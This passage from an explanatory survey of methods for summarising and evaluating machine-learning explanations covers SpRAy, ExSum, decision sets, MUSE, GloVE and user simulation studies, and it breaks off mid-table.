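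The researchers also edited photos to test whether the tag caused the prediction, since a heatmap alone doesn't prove this. Cutting the tag out of horse photos made the classifier much less confident that they showed horses, but had little effect on a neural network trained for the same task. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse example shows only that SpRAy can find a known fault. The fault SpRAy found in the neural network is better evidence that clustering helps, because the researchers had missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network required square images, so the developers had padded photos that were not square. In aeroplane photos, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use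 it as a cue. The aeroplane heatmaps had large eigengaps, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Delzer and Bender note that inspecting individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts. Clustering covers many more predictions but can't establish this either. If the classifier used the same shortcut for every horse photo, the heatmaps might form a single cluster that doesn't stand out. The result also depends on how the method measures similarity and forms clusters. Delzer and Bender point out that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other techniques.

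A person still has to inspect the clusters for each class, which takes a long time if there are hundreds of classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how clearly a class's clusters separate, so people can start with the most suspicious classes. According to *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a summary by the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer HHI, researchers have since found similar shortcuts in much larger collections, including ImageNet. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) describes programs that carry out the whole procedure.

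### Grouping patients by explanation

Clustering finds groups that nobody has defined in advance, and a person then has to work out what each group means. With yes/no features, a simpler option is to group all the instances that have exactly the same explanation. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to study a classifier for a hospital in New York. The classifier predicted whether the hospital would admit patients or send them home, based on the drugs they had received in the emergency department. An early prediction would let staff prepare a bed sooner.

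Their method explains a prediction by removing drugs from the patient's list until the prediction changes. At each step it removes the drug that affects the classifier's score most. It then restores any drugs that turned out to be unnecessary, and the remaining set is the explanation. The user works through three displays:

- a summary of the classifier's scores, with a confusion matrix
- a list of explanations, with the number of patients each one covers and how often the classifier was right about them
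- a table of the individual patients behind a chosen explanation

The second display also gives each group's odds ratio. This is the ratio of admitted patients to patients sent home in the group, divided by the same ratio for all other patients. An odds ratio near 1 means that the group's explanation is little help in predicting admission.

The first dataset contained 5,980 patients. Sodium chloride, a fluid that patients receive through a drip, was the most common explanation, but the predictions it explained were often wrong. In the individual records, the classifier predicted admission when a patient had received other drugs as well, and discharge when the patient had received only the fluid. The odds ratio for sodium chloride was not significantly different from 1. Doctors use it mainly to support other treatments, so it made medical sense that it was a poor predictor. The classifier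 also did poorly on patients who had received a contrast medium for a scan. It did not have the scan's result, so a better algorithm would not have solved the problem.

The team therefore collected data on 154,580 patients, including their diagnoses. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the new data, the AUC was 0.68 without diagnoses and 0.88 with them.

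Both figures were misleading. For the classifier without diagnoses, the largest group in the display was 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of those in the test data. The classifier predicted that all of them would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394. The team suspected a recording error, and when they left out these patients, the AUC rose to 0.80. For the classifier with diagnoses, nearly all the explanations consisted of diagnoses, so it was little more than a table of admission rates for each diagnosis. Its predictions also came too late to save time, because doctors decide on admission when they make the final diagnosis. The team concluded that the less accurate classifier, based only on drugs, was more useful.

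This case shows that experts can use grouped explanations to find problems in the data that accuracy figures don't reveal. But the doctor and the machine learning expert who used the tool were also co-authors of the paper, and the team did not compare it with other ways of inspecting the predictions. The method works best when explanations are short and many patients share them. If almost every patient had a different explanation, the second display would be nearly as long as the list of patients. *SUBPLEX* (2020) presents another visual tool for studying explanations by subpopulation, which its developers designed with machine learning researchers.

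### Testing whether combined explanations help people find a bias

A later experiment did include comparison groups. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) asked 100 people to assess two classifiers that sorted houses into high and low prices. One was 88.3% accurate but had a bias towards giving larger houses lower prices. The other was 82.0% accurate.

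The researchers assigned 25 people to each of four displays. Two were tables of individual houses, one with explanations and one without. The other two were histograms that combined many houses, again with and without explanations. The histograms let people compare subsets, such as houses with high and low predicted prices, or correct and incorrect predictions. The histograms with explanations also showed how important each feature was within a subset.

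People who saw combined explanations detected the bias significantly more often than people who saw individual ones. The researchers concluded that individual explanations may make people worse at this task. They chose a bias that people could find with any of the four displays, and expected histograms to have a greater advantage with larger datasets or more complicated errors.

This was work in progress, and the evidence is modest. The groups were small, and the p-values for detecting the bias, 0.031 and 0.036, were not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A quarter of those who noticed the bias did not change how much they trusted the classifier. One participant wrote, "If the data says it's true, then it's true I suppose".

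### Combining explanations by type of utterance

A summary of the whole dataset may have little to do with the prediction a user wants to understand. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, using classifiers that detect whether a customer in a chat is a person or a language model. They sorted parts of the customers' messages by dialogue act, which is what the customer is doing, such as stating which area a hotel should be in. For each act, they then combined the attributions to list the most influential words and phrases.

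When customers stated their travel needs, for example, phrases such as "any recommendations?" pointed to a language model, while "my wife" and "friends" pointed to a person. A single list for the whole dataset contained phrases that were less relevant to the message in question.

The researchers compared the two kinds of list with a deletion test similar to van der Linden and colleagues' test. Removing up to 20 top-ranked words from a message changed the prediction more when the words came from the lists for its dialogue acts than when they came from the global list. The difference was significant for hotel and travel conversations, for both classes and both formulas for combining the attributions.

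Part of this advantage may come from overlap. Removing a word has no effect if the message doesn't contain it, and a list made from similar messages is more likely to share words with the message being tested. The advantage still matters to a user who wants context for one prediction, but it doesn't mean that the specific lists describe the classifier as a whole any better. The drawback of smaller groups is that each list draws on fewer examples and the user has more lists to read. If every message were its own group, the lists would just be local explanations.

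Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 13 people, who preferred the new explanations to a plain list of attributions in 69% of 52 comparisons. But the new version also explained the prediction in full sentences, so we can't tell from the survey whether people liked the grouping itself.

### Merging, selecting and summarising in one pipeline

Recent methods combine several of these techniques. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, present a method for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. Averaging attributions for each point in time works poorly here, because the same peak may come slightly earlier in one heartbeat than in another. L2GTX therefore describes the series in terms of events, namely rises, falls, peaks and valleys. It has five steps:

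1. **Explain a sample.** L2GTX takes 15 or 30 series from each class and makes many altered copies of each one. It groups similar events in the copies and, much like LIME, fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the number of events in each group. It keeps the groups with the largest weights.
2. **Merge similar groups.** A peak near the same time and of about the same height may appear in the explanations of many series. L2GTX merges such groups, and the user can choose how aggressively it does so.
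3. **Score the merged groups.** It uses the same square-root formula as submodular pick, with groups of events in place of words.
4. **Select series.** It greedily picks series that together cover the most important groups.
5. **Summarise.** For each merged group, it reports the mean and standard deviation of the events' properties, such as the start and length of a rise or the time and height of a peak.

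One of the six test datasets contained light measurements of coffee beans, each a series of 286 values. Two different neural networks relied on the region between positions 210 and 240. The summaries mainly listed high peaks for Robusta beans, and valleys and lower peaks for Arabica. This matches what chemists have reported about the two kinds of bean. A chart of important positions would have shown the region but not the difference in shape.

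Mekonnen and colleagues report that merging the groups more aggressively made the summaries shorter without making them less faithful to the classifier. However, their measure of faithfulness could hardly have detected a loss. It is the average R² of the local explanations for the selected series, where R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that an explanation accounts for. L2GTX fits these explanations before merging, so merging can affect the average only by changing which series it selects. Even that effect was probably small, because the number of series to select was as large as the sample from each class.

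The measure is more useful as a check on the local explanations. The average R² ranged from about 0.5 to 0.83, depending on the dataset and the network. It was lowest for a set of artificial curves, where the explanations missed about half of the variation in the output of one network that classified the curves almost perfectly. A summary built from these explanations can't be expected to recover the missing variation.

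A more direct test would use the summary to predict the classes of new series and count how often those predictions match the classifier's. This would require a rule for turning the listed events into a prediction, which L2GTX does not provide. Mekonnen and colleagues have not yet tested the summaries on people either, but they suggest doing so with experts in each field.

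## Writing general statements about the classifier and scoring them

Someone who reads many explanations of a sentiment classifier may get the impression that positive words raise its score. This is hard to test because it doesn't specify which words count as positive or how much they should raise the score, so almost any new explanation will seem to fit. To make it testable, the reader has to state which cases it covers and what should happen in them. Then anyone can count how often it holds on new cases.

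### Scoring a rule about attributions

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, do this for feature attributions. The name is short for "explanation summary", which is a set of rules. Each rule states which words it covers and gives a range in which their attributions should fall. For a word u in a text, let a(u) be 1 if the rule covers the word and 0 if not. Let b(u) be the range the rule gives, and e(u) the word's actual attribution. A rule then has three scores:

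- **Coverage** is the share of all words that the rule covers: P(a(u) = 1).
- **Validity** is the share of covered words whose attributions fall in the range: P(e(u) ∈ b(u) | a(u) = 1).
- **Sharpness** measures how narrow the range is. It is the average, over the covered words, of 1 − P(e(w) ∈ b(u)), where w is a word picked at random from all the texts.

A range that includes every possible attribution has a validity of 100% but a sharpness of zero.

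The loan classifier illustrates the trade-offs between the scores. Its eight applicants have three SHAP attributions each, or 24 in total. For applicant 2, high income has an attribution of 7/24, or about 0.29. A reader who saw only this explanation might expect a similar attribution for everyone with a high income.

| Statement | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high income has an attribution of 0.25 to 0.35 | 17% | 25% | 92% |
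| A high income has an attribution of 0 to 0.30 | 17% | 100% | 63% |
| A high income has an attribution of 0.25 to 0.35 if the record is clean and there is no guarantor | 4% | 100% | 92% |

The first statement is true only of applicant 2. The other three applicants with high incomes have attributions between 0.04 and 0.08. The reader can correct the statement by widening the range, which makes it less precise, or by adding conditions, which makes it apply to fewer people.

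The same problem can arise with a sentiment classifier. Suppose a reader sees one explanation in which the word "memorable" has a high attribution, and expects similar words to have similar attributions. If their attributions vary a lot, a narrow range will miss most of them, and a range wide enough to include most of them won't help much in predicting the attribution of any one word.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the informal understanding that people derive from a handful of local explanations. Small samples tend to understate how much attributions vary, which is one reason for caution. Suppose a reader has seen n attributions for some kind of word and uses the lowest and highest as the range. If those n are a random sample, the next attribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. The expected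 validity is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 82% for ten attributions and 94% for 30. But ten short reviews may contain only three strongly positive adjectives, which lowers the expected validity to 50%. The formula does not apply to submodular pick, because its instances are not a random sample.

A fair test of a rule uses cases that weren't used to write it. It also compares the rule's validity with the validity expected by chance, since a wide range contains many attributions of every kind. In the loan example, 9 of all 24 attributions fall in the range from 0 to 0.30, so a validity of 38% would be no better than chance. The second statement in the table has a validity of 100%.

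The writer can also use the scores to see where a summary is incomplete, because low coverage means many words have no rule. Zhou says in MIT's *Unpacking black-box models* that the framework gives a clear picture of what people know about the model and "more importantly what we don’t know about it".

ExSum tests whether a person has summarised the attributions correctly, but it doesn't test the attributions themselves. If SHAP or LIME misrepresents the classifier, a rule with perfect validity will misrepresent it too. A reader also can't tell directly from the rules which class the classifier will choose.

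### Describing predictions with sets of rules

Other summaries describe the predictions themselves. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed collections of if-then rules that people can read in any order. They compared these decision sets with decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones did not. A decision list for the loan classifier might be:

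1. If there is a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if income is low, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the record is clean, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Read on its own, the third line seems to promise a loan to applicant 6, who has a clean record. But the second line has already refused this applicant because of a low income. A decision set avoids the problem by putting all the conditions for a rule in one place:

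- If income is high and the record is clean, approve.
- If there is a guarantor, approve.

Applicants who match neither rule get a default answer, in this case a refusal. If an applicant matches rules that give different answers, a tie-breaking procedure determines the answer.

In a user study, people answered multiple-choice questions 17% more accurately and 22% faster with decision sets than with decision lists. Their written descriptions of a class were also three times as accurate with decision sets. Participants tended to describe both kinds of model as a series of separate conditions, which is correct only for a decision set. A drawback of decision sets is that the default answer or a tie-break, rather than the rules alone, decided 14% to 22% of cases in the experiments.

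Lakkaraju and colleagues designed decision sets to replace complicated classifiers, but the same rules can describe an existing classifier. The method then treats the classifier's predictions as the correct answers, even when they are wrong. Fidelity usually rises as the description gets longer. For the loan classifier:

| Description | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 5/8 (63%) |
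| Approve only if there is a guarantor | 1 | 7/8 (88%) |
| Approve only if there is a guarantor, or if income is high and the record is clean | 3 | 8/8 (100%) |

Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how much the reader values brevity. If each condition carries a penalty of λ, the guarantor rule scores 7/8 − λ and the full description scores 1 − 3λ. The full description scores higher if λ is less than 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points, which is the average fidelity that each of its two extra conditions adds.

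Fidelity also depends on who applies, so a rule's score on one population may be a poor guide to its score on another. If only one applicant in ten has a guarantor, and the other answers remain evenly split, the fidelity of the guarantor rule falls to 77.5%. The rule "approve only if income is high and the record is clean" reaches 92.5%, although it matched the classifier on only five of the eight applicants in the original table.

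### Rules for the part of the data that interests the reader

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, let readers choose how to divide up the population. Their method, MUSE, produces rules on two levels. The outer level defines groups of instances and the inner level describes the predictions within each group. A bank officer interested in guarantors could get this description:

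- **With a guarantor:** approve.
- **Without a guarantor:** approve if income is high and the record is clean, and otherwise refuse.

MUSE starts by collecting combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the data. It then searches for a set of rules that matches the classifier's predictions, covers most instances, and has few conditions and little overlap. The user can limit the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best set is impractical, but the search is guaranteed to find one that scores at least about a fifth as high.

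The researchers used MUSE to describe a neural network that predicted whether people had depression, using the records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, the description reached a fidelity of about 80%, while other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. Rules this long are hard to remember, and their predictions still differ from the network's in about one case in five.

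In a user study, 33 people each answered five questions about the network using one of three descriptions. Another 11 people answered the same questions using versions of MUSE's rules organised around the features in each question.

| Description | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231 |
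| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 |

Customisation probably helped people find the relevant rules quickly. But the researchers marked the answers against the description, not the network, so the scores don't measure how well people could predict the network's answers. Suppose a description has a fidelity of 85% and readers apply it correctly 94.5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, readers will predict the network's answer correctly about 81% of the time.

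### Summarising a language model's judgements

Decision sets need features with clear meanings, such as age or income, so they are harder to use for texts. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, address this problem for language models that judge whether a request is harmful. Their method, GloVE, writes rules about concepts rather than single words:

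1. **Explain individual judgements.** A language model suggests concepts that support each possible verdict. LIME identifies the words that influenced the judge, and a language model then checks the concepts against these words and discards those without support.
2. **Connect the concepts.** GloVE records which concepts supported a verdict and which ones spoke against it in the same request.
3. **Merge similar concepts.** A language model proposes names for each group of similar concepts. A program called FactReasoner estimates which name follows from the most concepts in the group, and GloVE merges those concepts under that name. It repeats this step several times.
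4. **Extract the rules.** Each rule gives a concept that leads to a verdict, often with concepts that point the other way.

In one example, the judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The local explanation was that the request mentioned cutting off heads and distressing imagery, even though the context was cooking. This explanation is more informative than a list of words because it suggests how to correct the judge, for instance by telling it to allow questions about cooking.

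Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on seven datasets and two judges. They compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from influential words.

| Judge | Fidelity of GloVE | Fidelity of GELPE |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 71–98% | 22–71% |
| LlamaGuard | 57–97% | 61–99% |

For LlamaGuard, GloVE had higher fidelity than GELPE on only one of the seven datasets. However, its F1 scores were much higher on three of them (0.66 against 0.08 on one), which suggests that GELPE often matched the judge by giving the more common verdict. High fidelity can also be uninformative on a dataset such as HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. If the judge labels nearly all of them harmful, the rule "everything is harmful" will match it almost perfectly.

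FactReasoner's checks made a large difference in some tests. Without them, GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on one dataset. The effect was mixed for LlamaGuard, and on two datasets fidelity was higher without the checks.

Gajcin and colleagues also added irrelevant text to the beginning and end of requests. On one dataset, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four points. The researchers present this as evidence that the rules are robust, but it also means that the rules no longer describe the judge well, because a good description should reproduce the judge's weaknesses. Someone who relied on the rules would not learn that irrelevant text could mislead the judge.

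In a user study, 18 people saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's verdicts on ten requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, but the difference was not significant. The GloVE group rated its rules as more useful (p = 0.04). The study had no group without rules, so we can't tell whether either method helped. The requests came from a dataset on which GloVE's fidelity was only 74% for one judge and 60% for the other, so even a person who applied the rules perfectly would have made many mistakes.

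Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules, and the wording may be part of the reason. When making predictions, GloVE applies a rule of the form "harmful if A, despite B" only if both A and B are present. A rule about requests to make weapons "despite" a video game context therefore does not apply to a request that never mentions a game, although most readers would expect the judge to find that request even more harmful.

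### Turning representative instances into rules

A single description of a class can become very long if the class contains several kinds of instance. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes a separate rule for each kind. The paper studies graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as academic papers connected by citations, using information about each member and its neighbours.

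The method first chooses exemplars, members that represent many others in their predicted class. For each member, it finds the k members of that class whose representations in the classifier are closest to its own. An exemplar represents every member that has it among these k nearest. The method picks exemplars greedily to represent as many members as possible, with the same 63% guarantee as submodular pick.

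A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar. From a sample of members that the exemplar represents, a sample of others, and a summary of their neighbours, it writes a short computer program that should return "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. The method runs the program and sends the cases it got wrong back to the language model, which revises the program. This repeats until the program is accurate enough or the method reaches its limit on attempts. The language model then translates the program into plain language. A class is described by all its exemplars' rules, and a member belongs to the class if it satisfies any of them.

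Fidelity ranged from 78% to 93% on eight datasets. Three older methods either failed to produce a usable result or reached at most 56%, but they were designed for small graphs such as molecules. Fidelity fell when the researchers chose exemplars at random or gave the language model only one attempt. These figures are for the programs, but readers see a translation, which may lose details or introduce mistakes and so needs to be tested separately.

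One of the rules revealed that a classifier predicting whether users of a question-and-answer website would stay active had learned the wrong pattern. The rule described inactive users as connected to other inactive users, although in the data they were mostly connected to active ones. When the researchers examined the classifier's predictions, they found that it had also labelled the neighbours as inactive. The rule accurately described the classifier, but it looked like a mistake because the language model had received the neighbours' predicted classes, not their true ones.

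Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare the written rules with diagrams of the same explanations. Participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The preference was weaker (36 to 24) and not significant for a question with a small, simple diagram. The study measured only preference, so it gives no evidence that people understood the classifier better after reading the text.

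### Lists of reasons that do not predict a class

Some summaries list the reasons for a class without giving enough information to predict it. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, describe image classifiers in terms of parts, such as a bird's head, wings and beak. Their method has five steps:

1. It divides each image into small regions.
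2. It finds a visually similar image in which people have already labelled the parts. For two of the three datasets, the researchers needed labels for only 15% of the images.
3. It transfers the labels to the matching regions of the new image.
4. It searches for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's score when everything else is blurred. One image may have several such sets.
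5. It replaces the regions with the names of the parts, then repeatedly picks the combination that accounts for the most remaining images.

The result is a list of combinations such as "head, wing and beak" or "head and body", with the share of images that each accounts for. Naming the parts makes it easier to combine explanations of different images, since a beak counts as a beak wherever it appears. But the method transferred the labels correctly only 84% of the time, so if errors were independent, it would name all the parts in a combination of three correctly about 60% of the time.

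Rathore and Tadepalli tested whether combinations from one set of images also accounted for new images of the same class. They did not measure fidelity, and they explain that the same combination could apply to several classes. "Head, wing and beak" may be enough for the classifier to recognise an albatross in one photo and a kite in another, because it also uses the shape and colour of those parts. A reader given only the part names could not tell which bird the classifier would predict. The researchers did not test the summaries on people.

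*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) looks for several reasons why a classifier predicts the same class, in data such as loan applications. A bank might refuse one applicant because of low income and high debt, and another because of unstable employment. A single ranking of features would mix these reasons together.

ProToMEx uses topic modelling, a technique for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It generates many artificial applications and records the classifier's decision on each. It converts each application into a "document" whose words are the feature values and the decision, repeating values typical of that decision. A topic that contains the word for "refused" is one possible pattern behind refusals.

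On artificial data with planted patterns, the topics' average similarity to those patterns was 0.62 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. On real data, the test counted how many of the features that were influential according to SHAP were missing from the topics for each instance. On a loan dataset with 13 features, an average of 5.3 features were influential, and the topics missed about 1.2 of them.

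This result is less impressive given that the topics for an application included 9.6 of the 13 features on average. A random selection of that size would miss about 1.4. By the same rough calculation, ProToMEx did worse than chance on the other three real datasets. The comparison with SHAP therefore provides little evidence that the topics capture the classifier's reasons. Georgara and colleagues did not measure how well the topics predict the classifier's decisions, and they left user studies to future work.

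### When a summary fits for the wrong reasons

High fidelity is not enough either, because when two features are closely linked, a description can use one in place of the other. In the earlier example, a high income and a clean payment record always go together in the files, so the rule "approve if there is a guarantor or a high income" matches every decision even though the classifier also checks the payment record.

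In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that someone could use this to hide discrimination. They built a classifier that used race and gender, among other features, to decide whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then modified MUSE so that it could not mention race or gender and favored features that experts considered appropriate, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this misleading description than if they saw its actual rules.

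The researchers also worked out when such a description must exist for an untrustworthy classifier. Suppose a reader accepts any description that disagrees with the classifier in at most a share ε of cases, as long as it includes the features they expect and no forbidden ones. A misleading description exists if

L + 2R + A ≤ ε

L is the error of the best readable description when all features are allowed. R is the error of the best model that imitates the classifier without the forbidden features. A is the extra error from describing that model in readable rules that also meet the reader's expectations. For example, if L is 5%, R is 3% and A is 2%, the total is 10%, so a reader who accepts a fidelity of 85% could receive a misleading description. R is small when the other features reveal the forbidden ones, as an address may reveal a person's race.

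Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately constructed misleading descriptions, so their study does not show how often ordinary methods produce them. But a method that scores descriptions only on fidelity and brevity does not favor the feature the classifier really uses over a substitute that scores equally well.

One possible safeguard is to compare reasons as well as predictions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* describes research on "internal fidelity" (2022), which measures how closely the description's feature attributions match the classifier's. The result depends on how the attributions treat linked features. The version of SHAP used for the loan classifier averages only over real applicants. If a description matches the classifier on all of them, the two will have identical attributions, even if they use different features. The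 method can tell them apart only if it includes unusual combinations, such as a high income with missed payments.

Another risk, Gajcin and colleagues warn, is that summaries written by language models often sound persuasive without reflecting the real causes of a decision. Suppose a judge labels every request that contains the word "kill" as harmful. A language model might summarise this as "the judge rejects violent requests", which would fit most of the data and seem reasonable. GloVE's check might not catch the mistake, because the word "kill" does support the concept of violence. A reader could test the summary by giving the judge a question about how to kill a frozen computer program and a violent request that avoids the word.

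## Testing whether a reader can predict the classifier

A description can match the classifier on every instance and still leave readers unable to predict its output. Researchers check this with simulation tests, in which people study some of the classifier's predictions, often with explanations, and then predict its output for other inputs.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the two most common designs. In a forward test, people predict the classifier's output for a new input. Theirs had four steps:

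1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the classifier's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations.

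In a counterfactual test, people see an input and the classifier's prediction for it, then predict what the classifier will do with an edited version. Hase and Bansal's participants did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

A forward test comes closer than a counterfactual test to measuring global understanding, because people can pass a counterfactual test with purely local knowledge. For the loan classifier, the rule "approve only if income is high and the record is clean" is correct for applicant 2 and for everyone who differs from applicant 2 in one answer. A reader who believes this rule will get a perfect score in a counterfactual test with single edits to that application, but will be right only about applicant 8 in a forward test on the other four applicants.

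### Keeping the answers out of the test

The test instances must differ from the ones people have studied. Someone who has seen the bank refuse applicant 6 can repeat that answer from memory without knowing the reason. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same instances for both explanation and prediction.

The test must also hide any explanation that reveals the prediction. People who see the SHAP attributions for applicant 2 can add them to the population average of 15/24 and get 1, which means approval, without knowing anything about the bank. A heatmap can reveal the prediction too. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe a bird detector whose heatmap always marks the upper half of the photo if the model finds a bird, and the lower half if it doesn't. Anyone who noticed this would get a perfect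 score. A counterfactual test can show an explanation of the original prediction because people have to predict the output for a different input.

Finally, as with Sixt and colleagues' image grid, the score needs to be compared with a baseline, the accuracy of people who study the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal measured it on the same participants before showing them any explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that some of the improvement can then come from practice. They used separate groups, which avoids the problem but usually requires more participants because some people are better at the task than others.

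### Balancing right and wrong predictions

Even with a baseline, a reader may score high while knowing little about the classifier. Suppose a classifier sorts photos into cats and dogs and is right 90% of the time. One reader has never seen any of its predictions and names the animal in each photo. Another has studied the classifier and predicts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows how they would score on 100 photos.

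| Reader | Random test (90 right, 10 wrong) | Balanced test (50 right, 50 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Names the animal | 90% | 50% |
| Has studied the classifier | 80% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

On the random test, the reader who knows nothing about the classifier and just names the animal gets the highest score. The balanced test includes as many wrong predictions as right ones, so naming the animal scores only 50%. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so always choosing the same class also scores only 50%.

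If a test includes many of the classifier's errors, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a participant's score does not show how often they would predict the classifier correctly in everyday use. It is therefore best to report accuracy separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions, so that others can weight the two as they need. Participants should also know that the test is balanced, since they would otherwise reasonably expect the classifier to be mostly right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) makes a different distinction in its user study with photos of birds, scoring separately whether participants chose the class that the model predicted and whether they chose the true class.

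### Five explanation methods for text and tables

Hase and Bansal's experiment used two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tested five kinds of explanation:

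- **LIME**, with weights for five features
- **Anchor**, a rule under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same, such as the presence of a certain word
- **Decision boundary**, a series of small edits that leads to a different prediction
- **Prototype**, the most similar typical case, with the features that made it similar
- **Composite**, a combination of the other four

The table gives average accuracy without explanations and the percentage-point change with each method. The first two columns of figures combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

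| | Reviews | Personal data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and p = 0.032 for prototypes). Even these are somewhat uncertain, because the table contains 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

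No method significantly improved participants' performance on the forward tests, which are the better measure of global understanding. Memory may be part of the reason, since participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. In the counterfactual tests, they could see the explanation while predicting.

Some explanations also didn't apply to the edited input. The classifier rated one review as positive, and Anchor's rule for this prediction required the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced several words, including that one, so the rule didn't help readers predict that the rating would change to negative. Across the various explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct.

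Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings predicted the classifier better.

### Heatmaps and new images

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a forward test with heatmaps (saliency maps). Sixty-four participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a neural network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could study 12 similar examples: six in which the network had detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, but nobody saw one for the test photo.

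Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores for each class made no significant difference. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of outputs correctly when the network correctly found the animal, but did worse than chance on false alarms (46.9%) and misses (36.7%). They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

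Unusually, the network was wrong about most of the test photos (eight of 14), so someone who always expected an error would have scored 57.1%, only slightly less than the group with heatmaps. The researchers also chose photos with middling scores, because people in pilot studies found the network's answers easy to predict for high-scoring photos and almost impossible for photos near the threshold. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well people would predict the network's answers on ordinary photos.

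The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Among participants who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named as important to the network were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. But a reader who knows that the network uses ears can't tell from that alone how much its score will fall if the ears are hidden. Heatmaps also can't show general properties such as brightness or contrast, and they mark very little when the network misses an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that explanations of single instances are not enough and recommend combining them with global ones.

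Colin and colleagues' experiment was larger and had separate groups for six kinds of heatmap. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. They couldn't see the explanations during the test but could look back at the examples they had studied, so they had less to remember. A control group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any kind of heatmap made people pay more attention.

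The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations. A utility score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

| Task | Utility of the six methods | Methods significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|
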